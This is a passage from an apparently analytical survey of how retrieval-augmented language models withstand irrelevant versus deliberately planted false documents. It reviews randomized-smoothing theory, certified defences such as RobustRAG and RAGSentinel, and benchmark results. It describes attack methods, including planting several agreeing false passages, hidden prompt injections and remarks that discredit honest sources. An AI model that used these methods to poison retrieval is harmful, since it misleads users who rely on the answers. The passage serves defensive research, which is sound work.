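There is a theorem on the other side. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that no change shorter than a certain radius can alter the result, however cleverly an attacker chooses it. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the radius as

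$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The better the original classifier copes with noise, the larger p_a and the radius become. Cohen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a robust smoothed classifier only has to make the original one accurate under noise. This is the best theoretical argument for transfer, because practice on random errors does produce protection against chosen ones.

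But the protection covers only small changes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the right label to 99 per cent of the noisy copies and the same wrong label to the rest. The radius is then about 1.16. For an image of 784 pixels, the noise has a typical length of σ√784, or 14. So a classifier that almost always withstands random noise of length 14 is guaranteed to withstand chosen changes only up to about a twelfth as long.

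Smoothing works because the noise and the attack overlap. If an attacker shifts an image slightly, the noisy copies of the shifted image look almost like those of the original, so the vote can't change much. RetRobust's noise has no such overlap with planted documents, because real search results almost never contain anything like the false Nobel report. RetRobust also answers only once, instead of voting over many noisy copies.

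The false report differs from the true one only in replacing Ernaux's name with Houellebecq's, but this changes what the report claims. A small change to an image of a four is different, because a person still sees a four and the classifier should too. A model that ignored changes like the swapped name could not read documents. It would also miss the difference between a report on the 2021 prize and one on the 2022 prize.

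The point about averages and maxima also applies to documents, since it requires no geometry. The factor of √d does not carry over, because a list of passages has no obvious number of dimensions and a language model's switch from one name to another need not happen at a nearly flat boundary. Planted documents can also push the true reports out of the top k, whereas an altered image still contains the evidence for the right label. For retrieval, the number of documents the attacker controls is a more useful measure of an attack's size.

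### Five documents and a vote

Suppose a system reads five documents separately, takes one answer from each and returns the most common answer. Each document is false with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and every false document names Houellebecq, which is the worst case for the vote. The false answer wins if at least three documents are false:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.2^i\, 0.8^{5-i} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

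A researcher who tested the system on such documents would measure an accuracy of about 94 per cent. But an attacker who plants three documents that agree wins every time. Planting fewer also helps the attacker, because accidental errors can supply the missing votes:

| Planted documents (of five) | Chance that the false answer wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 18.1% |
| 2 | 48.8% |
| 3 | 100% |

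Reading more documents helps far more against accidental errors than against attackers. With eleven documents, the chance of an accidental false majority falls to about 1.2 per cent, while the attacker has to write six documents instead of three. The chance of an accidental majority is this low only if the documents' errors are independent. If the five pages all copied one news agency, they would be wrong together 20 per cent of the time.

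Voting does give a guarantee when the attacker controls few documents. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents and an attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. If Ernaux leads by more than one vote among the nine that remain, she wins whatever the planted document contains. In general, k′ planted documents cannot change the winner if the leader's margin among the remaining honest documents is greater than k′.

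### RobustRAG

The vote is safe only if the model reads each document separately. In ordinary RAG, all the passages share one input, so a planted passage can include a remark that discredits the others, as the one about "outdated pages" does. If the model reads that passage by itself, the remark can't affect how it reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which is built on this principle. The model answers the question once from each passage, or from each small group of passages, and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. The system then combines the answers.

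Simple voting fails on free text, because "Annie Ernaux" and "The winner was Ernaux" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts every keyword at most once per answer, and discards those that occur in too few answers. The threshold for short questions is

$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\; 3)$$

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. If nine honest passages yield "Ernaux" and one planted passage yields "Houellebecq", n is 10 and the threshold is 2, so "Houellebecq" drops out. If only four honest passages yield an answer, n is 5 and the threshold is 1, and the planted name survives. At these settings, at least five honest passages have to yield an answer before the filter is certain to remove a single planted name.

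A second version combines the passages while the model writes. At each step, the system adds up the next-word probabilities that the model assigns after reading each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage has a limited effect on the total.

The guarantee is a worst-case statement of the kind at the start of this section. A defence is τ-robust on a question if

$$M\big(F(q, S'), a\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } S' \in A(S, k')$$

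where M scores the answer, and A(S, k′) contains every list that results from inserting k′ passages with any content at any rank. The attacker may know everything about the system. To calculate τ for the keyword version, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords from the honest passages by count. Common keywords always survive and very rare ones never do, so the attacker can only decide the fate of those in between. The program tries every combination of these, has the model answer from each, and records the worst score.

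This calculation is stricter than a trial attack, which cannot rule out a better one. With one planted passage among ten Google results, the keyword version using Mistral-7B guaranteed correct answers to 38 per cent of questions from RealtimeQA, a set of news quizzes, and 26 per cent from Natural Questions. Its measured accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack was 72 and 64 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, where plain voting works, the guaranteed share was 71 per cent.

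Xiang and colleagues set aside parametric knowledge as unreliable and assume that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. This assumption is harder to meet than "most documents are honest", because an irrelevant document is honest but does not support the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that only about three in ten Google search results contain the correct answer, so three planted passages would be enough to match the useful ones in a set of ten.

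Noise-robust training might help here indirectly. A model that recognizes unhelpful passages will output "I don't know" more reliably, so fewer honest documents will add wrong names to the count.

### ReliabilityRAG

Keywords lose much of what the documents contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust, then gives those documents to the model in full. A natural language inference model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. If the documents ranked first, second and fourth name Ernaux and the other two name Houellebecq, the system keeps the three that name Ernaux. If two documents name each author, it keeps the pair that includes the top-ranked document, and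 that pair may be the attacker's.

Ranking helps because search companies have spent decades fighting people who try to push their pages up the results, so an attacker should find first place harder to reach than tenth. For long lists, a variant draws small random samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the resulting answers.

The theorem for the main version covers attackers who control at most a fifth of the documents. If the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the probability that the chosen set contains no planted document is at least

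$$1 - e^{-O(k)}$$

for large enough k, which means that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the system retrieves more documents. With a perfect checker, the system keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are a majority.

The limit on the checker's mistakes is strict. The rate at which it finds false contradictions between honest documents must be below μ/m, where m is the number of honest documents and μ is a constant below one half. With eight honest documents out of ten, the rate must be below 6.25 per cent. With 40 out of 50, it must be below 1.25 per cent, so the checker has to be more accurate as the list grows. Shen and colleagues used a checker with about 91 per cent accuracy on a standard test and 70 per cent on a deliberately hard one. Those figures count every kind of mistake, not just false contradictions, so they don't show whether the checker meets the limit.

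The proof also requires that planted documents contradict honest ones. That is a reasonable assumption when an attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong name. It is less reasonable for a page that misleads by omission, such as the accurate page of betting odds that favoured Houellebecq.

### PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel

Two defences from 2026 save time by looking for outliers among vectors instead of asking the model for a separate answer from each document.

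*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved, which gives 56 groups when K = 8 and n = 3. It represents each group as a vector and picks the one at the center of the smallest ball that covers more than half of all the groups. It then averages the vectors of the passages in that group, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the language model answers from this average.

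The guarantee requires groups without a planted passage to be a majority:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

where ε is the number of planted passages. This is stricter than an honest majority of passages, because one planted passage contaminates every group that includes it. With eight passages in groups of three, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers a single planted passage, whereas a vote among eight separate answers could in principle survive three.

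The theorem limits how far an attack can move the selected vector. Suppose a ball of radius R around the original selection still covers a majority of groups after any permitted attack. Then the angle between the vectors selected with and without the attack is at most 2R. The practical calculation is approximate and gives a looser limit. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, with one passage from PoisonedRAG among eight, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have nothing in common by this measure, so a vector within the 70-degree limit could still have a very different meaning. The limit also does not guarantee that the model's answer stays the same.

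Tan and colleagues say in the main text that their theorem requires only that most groups be clean, but in an appendix they also assume that every group with a planted passage lies far from most of the clean groups. In their experiments, attack success stayed at 3 per cent or less even with four planted passages among twenty, which breaks the majority condition for every group size they tested.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) feeds the question to a separate encoder, first alone and then with each document, and records how each document changes the encoder's internal state as a vector. It shortens unusually long vectors and subtracts the average, which removes what the documents share, mainly the topic. It then computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, which a minority of outliers can't move far. It drops documents whose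 vectors point away from the median or from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the documents.

Under the theorem, the documents that remain are all honest if three conditions hold: fewer than half of the documents are planted, the honest ones form a tight cluster, and every planted one lies far enough from that cluster. The Houellebecq report might not meet the third condition, since Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a false document need not lie far from true ones.

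The theorem requires the honest vectors to be very close together. If one document in ten is planted, subtracting the average leaves the centre of the honest vectors a tenth as far from zero as it is from the planted vector. The theorem requires the centre's distance from zero to be more than 1.25 times the largest gap between any two honest vectors. That gap must therefore be less than 8 per cent of the distance between the centre and the planted vector. Ordinary search results are unlikely to be so uniform, since some contain the answer and some don't, so the theorem probably explains little of RAGSentinel's success in experiments.

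The method had considerable success when one document in ten was planted, keeping the success rate of PoisonedRAG attacks between 3 and 11 per cent across three models and three question sets. That rate rose only slightly when attackers knew the method but had no access to the encoder, for example from 8 to 11 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. When four or more of the ten documents were planted, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one, even though four is still a minority.

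### Accuracy on clean documents

A defence that discards documents will sometimes discard good ones. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly in each team's own tests. The planted document came from PoisonedRAG in every test except ReliabilityRAG's. In that test, the top-ranked passage contained a prompt injection, a hidden instruction telling the model to give the attacker's answer. The teams used different models and retrieved different documents, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

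| Defence | Model | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | One planted, no defence | One planted, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG (keywords) | Llama-2-7B | 57 | 56 | 33 | 55 |
| ReliabilityRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 66 | 31 | 60 |
| PRA-RAG | Vicuna-7B | 67 | 53 | 31 | 49 |
| RAGSentinel | Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 71 | 56 | 68 |

On short questions, RobustRAG lost at most 7 points, when the version that combines word probabilities was used with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA. Using larger groups of passages removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. Losses were larger for longer answers. When Llama-2-7B wrote short biographies, the keyword version lowered the average score given by a language-model judge from 72 to 62 out of 100.

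When ReliabilityRAG chose among ten documents, it lowered clean accuracy by at most one point on RealtimeQA and Natural Questions. It raised clean accuracy with the two smaller models, perhaps because the model also drops irrelevant documents before the comparison.

The drop in score from using PRA-RAG depended heavily on the model. On Natural Questions, it was 14 points for Vicuna-7B but only one for Mistral-7B. RAGSentinel caused no drop with Mistral-7B on MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing users, but a 15-point drop with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Keeping at most half of the documents is probably riskier when the answer depends on two of them.

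### Noise-robust methods in the same tests

Shen and colleagues and Quan and colleagues also tested InstructRAG and Astute RAG, providing early evidence on whether protection against irrelevant documents extends to deliberately misleading ones. On clean RealtimeQA questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 64 per cent with ordinary RAG and 66 with either method. When the top-ranked passage contained a prompt injection, ordinary RAG fell to 48 per cent, InstructRAG to 7 and Astute RAG to 3. When the lowest-ranked passage contained it, ordinary RAG scored 13 per cent, InstructRAG 15 and Astute RAG 5. Both methods have the model reason at length about the passages, which may give a hidden instruction more chance to affect the answer. The methods did better with a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions with the injection in the top passage, InstructRAG scored 49 per cent and Astute RAG 58, compared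 with 31 for ordinary RAG.

The tests with PoisonedRAG are closer to the Nobel example than prompt injections are, because they use false claims rather than orders. Quan and colleagues planted one false passage among ten for each of 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 40 per cent for ordinary RAG, 40 for InstructRAG and 10 for Astute RAG. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 38, 31 and 14 per cent. InstructRAG, which learned to pick out useful passages, gave little or no protection, while Astute RAG, which also consults the model's own knowledge, cut the success rate by more than half. Natural Questions suits Astute RAG, since language models can answer many of its questions from memory.

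## Experiments that swap irrelevant documents for false ones

Researchers can test whether protection against irrelevant documents carries over to false ones by keeping the system and questions the same and changing only the kind of bad document. Pu did this with BeliefRAG, the system that checks its evidence after each search. The questions were about recent news and came from RGB, Chen and colleagues' test set.

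In one test, Pu replaced 80 per cent of the retrieved passages with unhelpful ones. BeliefRAG answered 87 per cent of questions correctly, three points fewer than with clean passages. Ordinary RAG scored 80 per cent, a system that always searches several times scored 81, and a version of Corrective RAG scored 82.

In another test, the passages supported a wrong answer. BeliefRAG gave that answer to 25 per cent of questions, compared with 35 to 41 per cent for the competing systems, and gave the correct answer to only 30 per cent. BeliefRAG had the best results on both tests, but it was nearly immune only to the unhelpful passages, not to the false ones.

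All the systems used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the same retriever, answer prompt and limit of three searches, so the differences between them come from their rules for searching, dropping passages and answering. Pu's version of Corrective RAG drops poor passages, rewrites the query and searches again, but it does not fully reproduce the original.

BeliefRAG's lead over the other systems is uncertain. Pu used 100 questions per dataset in the main experiments and gives no separate number for RGB. With 100 questions, chance could move each of these percentages by about seven to ten points. The gap between 87 and 30 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but the two tests may not have left the same amount of correct text in the input, so some of the gap may reflect missing evidence. The same model answered the questions and judged whether the answers were correct.

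### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

BeliefRAG's conflict score was high enough to trigger a correction in 72 per cent of cases with false evidence, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary questions. But detecting that two Nobel reports disagree doesn't reveal which one is false. The verifier, the step that scores the evidence, is instructed not to use outside knowledge, and the model is instructed to base its final answer only on the documents unless they don't contain one. Even if gpt-oss-120b has learned that Ernaux won, these rules give it little opportunity to use that knowledge. Chen and colleagues warned the model that documents might contain errors, and a similar warning might have improved BeliefRAG's results.

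Training on ordinary data also made part of BeliefRAG ignore conflict between passages. That part is a formula that estimates whether the model can already answer correctly, using scores for relevance, support, conflict and other factors. Pu fitted its weights on 300 questions from HotpotQA, where the retrieved passages almost never contradicted each other, and the weight for conflict came out as exactly zero. BeliefRAG reacts to contradictions only because Pu wrote a separate rule for them, which a method that learns entirely from ordinary search results would lack.

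The formula also worked less well on RGB's web snippets than on Wikipedia passages. Pu measured how often it scored a case the model would get right above one the model would get wrong. That rate fell from 0.775 to 0.651, and guessing would give 0.5.

### How much each kind of document costs

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, compared more kinds of bad text. Their test set, NoiserBench, draws up to 500 questions from each of eight sources. The model receives a passage containing the correct answer, usually with one kind of bad text, and chooses between the correct answer, two false answers and "Uncertain".

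Wu and colleagues made false passages by using Google results to find plausible wrong answers, then asking ChatGPT to write up to 50 words of realistic evidence for each. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first two columns of results are averages over seven question sets, and the last is an average over eight models on 300 questions from RGB.

| Text given to the model | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Eight models on RGB |
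|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| Correct passage only | 86.6 | 86.5 | 72.2 |
| Correct passage and irrelevant text | 88.7 | 86.6 | 62.3 |
| Correct passage and related text without the answer | 85.4 | 83.7 | 66.2 |
| Correct passage and misspelled text | 84.0 | 83.8 | 66.5 |
| Correct passage and text mixed with links or code | 86.9 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| Correct passage and strings of random words | 89.9 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
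| Correct passage and false text | 45.6 | 34.0 | 25.4 |

False text lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 41 points and Qwen2-7B's by more than 52, while no other kind of text lowered either score by more than three. On RGB, all eight models did worse with a correct passage and false text than with no text. Llama-3-70B, the best of the eight, scored 60 per cent with no text and 42 per cent with both.

Four of the eight models, including Llama-3-70B, lost no points on RGB when given irrelevant text, but lost between 34 and 50 when given false text. Another three lost between 19 and 28 points with irrelevant text and between 61 and 63 with false text. The eighth, Llama-2-13B, is hard to compare because it scored only 29 per cent even with the correct passage alone. The models that ignored irrelevant text also did somewhat better with false text. The ability to ignore irrelevant text could help a little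 against false text, or stronger models could be better at both tasks.

Wu and colleagues also wrote questions with false premises, such as which country hosted the 1980 football World Cup, when no World Cup was held that year. On average, the models identified the mistake 80 per cent of the time without documents, 88 per cent with accurate background documents, and only 34 per cent with documents that supported the false premise. Most of the models could reject these questions without help, but often failed to do so when a passage supported the false premise.

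The entailment filter of Yoran and colleagues should accept nearly all of the false passages that Wu and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues kept a passage only if BART-Large, the model in that filter, gave at least an 80 per cent probability that it supported its answer, and the filter's threshold is only 50 per cent. They tested one noise-robust method, Self-RAG, but reported its results only for random words, misspellings and links or code, not for false text.

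### Two documents out of ten

*Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a pure swap and tests several noise-robust methods. Its test set has a pool of correct and bad passages for each of more than 11,000 questions, and experimenters can draw any mixture from the pool. Irrelevant passages come from other questions, and "inconsequential" ones come from the right Wikipedia page but lack the answer. "Low quality" passages are badly formatted or contain errors on points other than the answer. GPT-4 wrote the "distracting" passages, which are counterfactual, by replacing the answer in a correct passage with a wrong one and rewording the rest.

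Zhang and colleagues designed four mixtures of ten passages. Two of the mixtures differ only in that one has two irrelevant passages where the other has two false ones. Both also contain two correct passages, two inconsequential ones and one of low quality. The last two columns of the next table cover these two mixtures. GPT-4 graded each answer, and the scores run from 0 to 100. Chain-of-Note is a prompt that asks the model to write notes on the passages and discuss their relevance before answering.

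| Model and method | 3 correct, 1 false | 3 correct, 3 false | 2 correct, 2 false | 2 correct, 4 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RAG | 75.2 | 46.8 | 69.9 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chain-of-Note | 75.6 | 47.5 | 74.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Corrective RAG | 65.1 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary RAG | 63.4 | 36.6 | 55.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Chain-of-Note | 67.3 | 43.8 | 63.3 | 41.4 |
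| Qwen-2.5-7B, Corrective RAG | 54.6 | 40.3 | 44.4 | 42.6 |

With ordinary RAG, replacing two irrelevant passages with false ones lowered each model's score by about 22 points. The number of correct passages stayed the same, so missing evidence can't explain the drop. This is the best evidence that resisting irrelevant text and resisting false text are separate abilities.

Chain-of-Note had opposite effects on the two models after the swap. With Llama, it went from four points ahead of ordinary RAG to almost twelve behind, while with Qwen it stayed about eight points ahead. A false passage is still relevant, so notes about relevance give the model no reason to reject it, but writing them may still help a model notice that passages disagree.

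Corrective RAG did better than expected for a method whose grader checks only whether a passage matches the question. The swap lowered its score by only 11 points with Llama and 2 with Qwen. With four false passages, it was level with ordinary RAG on Llama and nine points ahead on Qwen. It also beat ordinary RAG when there were three correct and three false passages. Refusals don't explain the nine-point lead, because with four false passages Qwen refused fewer questions under Corrective RAG than under ordinary RAG.

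One possible reason is that Corrective RAG's web search can bring in correct pages. Zhang and colleagues describe the search as optional and don't measure its effect separately from the grader's. In the two mixtures with one or two false passages, however, Corrective RAG scored 9 to 13 points below ordinary RAG, so an operator who expects few false documents would lose accuracy by using it.

The number of correct and false passages doesn't fully predict the results. With ordinary RAG, Llama scored 69.9 when given two correct and two false passages, but 46.8 when given three of each, even though the second mixture contained more correct text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to choose the best model and method in advance.

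They also tested SKR, which asks the model whether it needs documents before using any. With Llama, SKR's scores stayed between 38.6 and 40.1 on all four mixtures, mainly because the model rarely used the documents. Even when all ten passages were correct, SKR scored only 41.5, compared with 36.8 for Llama with no documents. Zhang and colleagues cite SKR's score of 40.6 with 10 per cent false passages as a sign of how harmful such passages are, but that is less than one point below its score with only correct passages.

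When only one kind of bad passage was added at a time, false passages did the most harm and irrelevant ones the least. With every kind except false passages, scores did not collapse until about 90 per cent of the passages were bad. The paper also traces Llama-3.1-8B's attention to each passage as it answered a question about the Greek goddess of spring growth. The model ignored the irrelevant passage in every layer, but once it attended to the false passage, that attention grew in later layers. This is only one example, but it fits the scores.

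In the hardest general test, none of the ten passages was correct and about a third were false. Llama scored 18.0 with ordinary RAG and 21.7 with Corrective RAG, both far below the 36.8 it scored with no documents. If Corrective RAG had reliably classified every passage as bad, it should have scored at least 36.8.

### Whether irrelevant text can help

In NoiserBench, strings of random words improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found that adding these strings alongside false text raised accuracy by more than 10 per cent on average. If that effect were real and general, operators could defend against false documents by adding random words to the input.

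In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) popularised the idea that irrelevant text can help. For each Natural Questions item, they placed a passage containing the answer just before the question in Llama-2-7B's prompt and added other passages above it. With the correct passage alone, the model answered 56.4 per cent of questions correctly. Adding one related passage without the answer reduced this to 42.8 per cent, while adding fourteen random passages instead raised it to 58.6 per cent.

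The biggest gains came from other settings. The accuracy of MPT, another 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 21.5 to 29.3 per cent with four random passages. When Llama-2-7B received four real search results, adding fifteen random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7 to 25.3 per cent. Cuconasu and colleagues describe gains like these as improvements of up to about 35 per cent, which is the relative change; the absolute gains are seven or eight percentage points. Reddit posts and meaningless strings of words also helped. But when the correct passage was far from the question, random passages greatly reduced Llama's accuracy.

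Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text might prevent a failure in which the model's attention becomes too concentrated. They used compressed versions of small models and capped answers at fifteen tokens. They instructed the models in the prompt to answer in at most five tokens, and to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer.

Two years later, *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and traced most of it to these settings. Under the original prompt, Llama-3-8B answered 14.6 per cent of questions correctly with the correct passage alone and 68.7 per cent with twelve random passages added. But 73.6 per cent of its outputs were blanks followed by a repeat of the instruction to extract at most five tokens. Other models stopped in mid-answer or wrote "NO-RES" when the answer was in the input. These failures were often most common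 with short inputs, so adding random text appeared to improve the model's reading because it prevented formatting errors.

Mazuryk and colleagues then removed the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, used each model's normal chat format and allowed 100 tokens. Llama-3-8B scored 87.0 per cent with the correct passage alone and 85.1 per cent with fourteen random passages added. Across five models, adding the fourteen passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The one exception was Qwen2.5-7B with a different prompt, where the added passages raised accuracy from 76.1 to 78.4 per cent. The original effect also appeared in uncompressed models, so compression did not cause it.

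Mazuryk and colleagues did not retest NoiserBench, but its results contain a similar warning sign. On RGB, adding random words raised the accuracy of Llama-2-13B from 29 to 72 per cent. That was nearly three quarters of the total gain across the eight models, and the other seven improved by an average of 2.3 points. A model that misses an answer in a correct passage but finds it once random words are added probably had trouble with the answer format. Wu and colleagues themselves list more standardized answers among the benefits of this kind of noise. There is therefore little reason to expect random words to protect a well-configured system from false documents, though none of these studies tested this with the corrected prompts.

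The corrected results also make tests on irrelevant documents less informative. If an ordinary 7- or 8-billion-parameter model loses at most two or three points to fourteen random passages, a noise-robust method has almost no room to improve on that test. The older figures for related passages without the answer also need rechecking, because the drop from 56.4 to 42.8 per cent came from the same restrictive settings and Mazuryk and colleagues used only random passages in their corrected tests.

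### Ordinary search results

All these experiments inserted bad documents on purpose. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead gave models whatever a search of Wikipedia returned. They tested eleven models on 1,500 questions, using two retrievers and between 5 and 100 passages per question, and ordered the passages in three ways. They measured whether retrieval made answers worse, whether more passages made them worse, and whether the order mattered.

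Their measure of harm from retrieval is the no-degradation rate,

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\big]$$

where f(q, k, o) is the correctness of the answer to question q with k passages in order o, f(q, 0) is its correctness without passages, and Z is the number of combinations. The term in the sum is 1 if retrieval did no harm and 0 if it did.

All eleven models scored above 80 per cent on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90. Cao and colleagues call these results surprisingly good and contrast them with the weak results from artificial documents. Their explanation is that real systems usually search credible sources, such as Wikipedia and trusted news sites. They mention attacks that insert false facts but say they did not set out to measure robustness to them. The high scores are therefore compatible with the large losses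 in NoiserBench and *Magic Mushroom*.

The no-degradation rate can also make a model look more robust than it is. A question that the model gets wrong without passages can't get worse, so it always counts as a success. Mistral-Large had a rate of about 86 per cent, which means it lost a correct answer on about 14 per cent of questions. If it could answer 60 per cent of the questions from memory, it would have lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers. Larger models sometimes had lower rates than smaller ones because they started with more correct answers to lose.

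Cao and colleagues also compared two prompts that resemble noise-robust methods. Asking the model to pick out the relevant passages before answering didn't improve robustness. They suspect that real search results contain unhelpful passages that are harder to recognize than artificial ones. Asking the model to draft an answer from memory and then read the passages with that draft in view consistently improved robustness, but tended to lower the best accuracy that retrieval could achieve. Astute RAG likewise outperformed InstructRAG in the PoisonedRAG tests by Quan and colleagues, so methods that use parametric knowledge did better than methods that only judge usefulness in two very different kinds of test.

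### How the false documents compare with planted ones

In some ways, the false passages in these experiments are weaker than what an attacker would write. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote them from general instructions, without testing several versions to see which one worked. Neither model was told to include remarks that discredit other sources, which is how CorruptRAG works.

The false passages also don't always agree. In one *Magic Mushroom* example, the question is how many *Beverly Hills Cop* films there are, and the reference answer is three. The model replied "four or five or six or seven", which suggests that the passages gave several different false numbers. An attacker with four passages would put the same number in all of them, and a system that looks for agreement would then be more likely to accept it.

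In another way, the experiments are harder on the system than a real attack. Researchers put the false passages directly into the model's input, whereas an attacker first has to get them into the top search results. Getting four false passages into the top ten may be easy for an obscure question but very difficult for one that thousands of reliable pages answer.

As with any test on counterfactual documents, a poor score is more informative than a good one. The passages also differ from ordinary misinformation, which often misleads by selecting or framing facts. The test set RAGuard uses ordinary misinformation written by people.

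Most of the best-known trained methods are also missing from these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues left out methods that require fine-tuning, to keep the comparison fair, and Pu compared rules for controlling searches, so neither tested RetRobust or the fine-tuned version of InstructRAG by swapping irrelevant passages for false ones. The training studies behind RAG-Bench and RbFT do compare fine-tuned models on both kinds of document.

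## Experiments that train models on bad documents

Researchers can test transfer more directly by training a model on one kind of bad document and testing it on another. In the cleanest version, they would train one copy of a model on irrelevant documents and another on correct passages only, then give both false documents. In 2024, Fang and colleagues came close to this by comparing their training method, RAAT, with simpler ones on a test set called RAG-Bench.

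### How RAAT works

RAAT stands for retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training. Each training example starts as a question with one passage that contains the correct answer. For the 2022 Nobel question, that could be a true report naming Ernaux. RAAT uses four versions of the example:

- the true report alone
- the true report and a related passage without the answer, such as the one about Gurnah
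- the true report and an irrelevant passage, such as the gardening tip
- the true report and a counterfactual passage, such as the one naming Houellebecq

For each version, the method computes the model's loss on the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}'(\theta, x', y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

Here x′ is the question with its passages, y is the correct answer, y_t is the t-th token of that answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss is small when the model gives "Annie Ernaux" a high probability.

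Ordinary training would lower the average of the four losses. RAAT instead lowers the largest:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{da \in DA} \mathcal{L}'(\theta, da(x), y)\Big]$$

where DA is the set of four versions. The method adds a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}'_{\max} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}'_{\max} - \mathcal{L}'_{\min})^2$$

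Suppose the losses are 0.2 for the true report alone, 0.2 with the gardening tip, 0.5 with the Gurnah passage and 1.2 with the false report. The model then trains on the version with the false report, and the penalty adds 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.2)² = 0.1, which brings the total loss to 1.3. Fang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the model from specializing in one type of noise, but a model can also reduce the gap between the highest and lowest losses by getting worse at the easiest version.

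Finally, a small extra layer has to name the type of noise in each version: none, related, irrelevant or counterfactual. Its classification loss joins the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way on 4,500 questions, with two passes through the set. The version with the largest loss usually contained a related or counterfactual passage, so most updates came from those versions.

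### The RAG-Bench results

RAG-Bench draws on the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. For each question, Fang and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia passages and kept the question only if at least two of them contained the answer. They made the counterfactual passage from one of the passages that contained the answer. The test set has 3,000 questions.

The table shows F1 with the correct passage alone, and how many points each version of Llama-2-7B lost when a bad passage joined it.

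| Training | Correct passage alone | Loss from irrelevant | Loss from related | Loss from counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.56 | 9.42 | 12.46 | 13.75 |
| Correct passages only | 80.31 | 0.98 | 7.05 | 7.23 |
| Top two search results | 80.04 | −1.05 (a gain) | 4.05 | 6.94 |
| RetRobust | 80.10 | 0.85 | 5.29 | 4.64 |
| Every noise type | 85.47 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 0.35 | 2.01 | 0.86 |

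The second and fourth rows come closest to a clean test of transfer. A model trained only on correct passages lost 7.23 points when given a false passage. RetRobust, which trains on a mix of good, low-ranked and random search results, lost 4.64, a little over a third less. With irrelevant text, RetRobust lost 0.85 points and the model trained only on correct passages lost 0.98. Irrelevant text did so little harm on this test that noise training could help mainly with related and false passages.

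Training on false text protected models much more against false passages. The model trained on every noise type lost 2.22 points when given a false passage, and RAAT lost 0.86.

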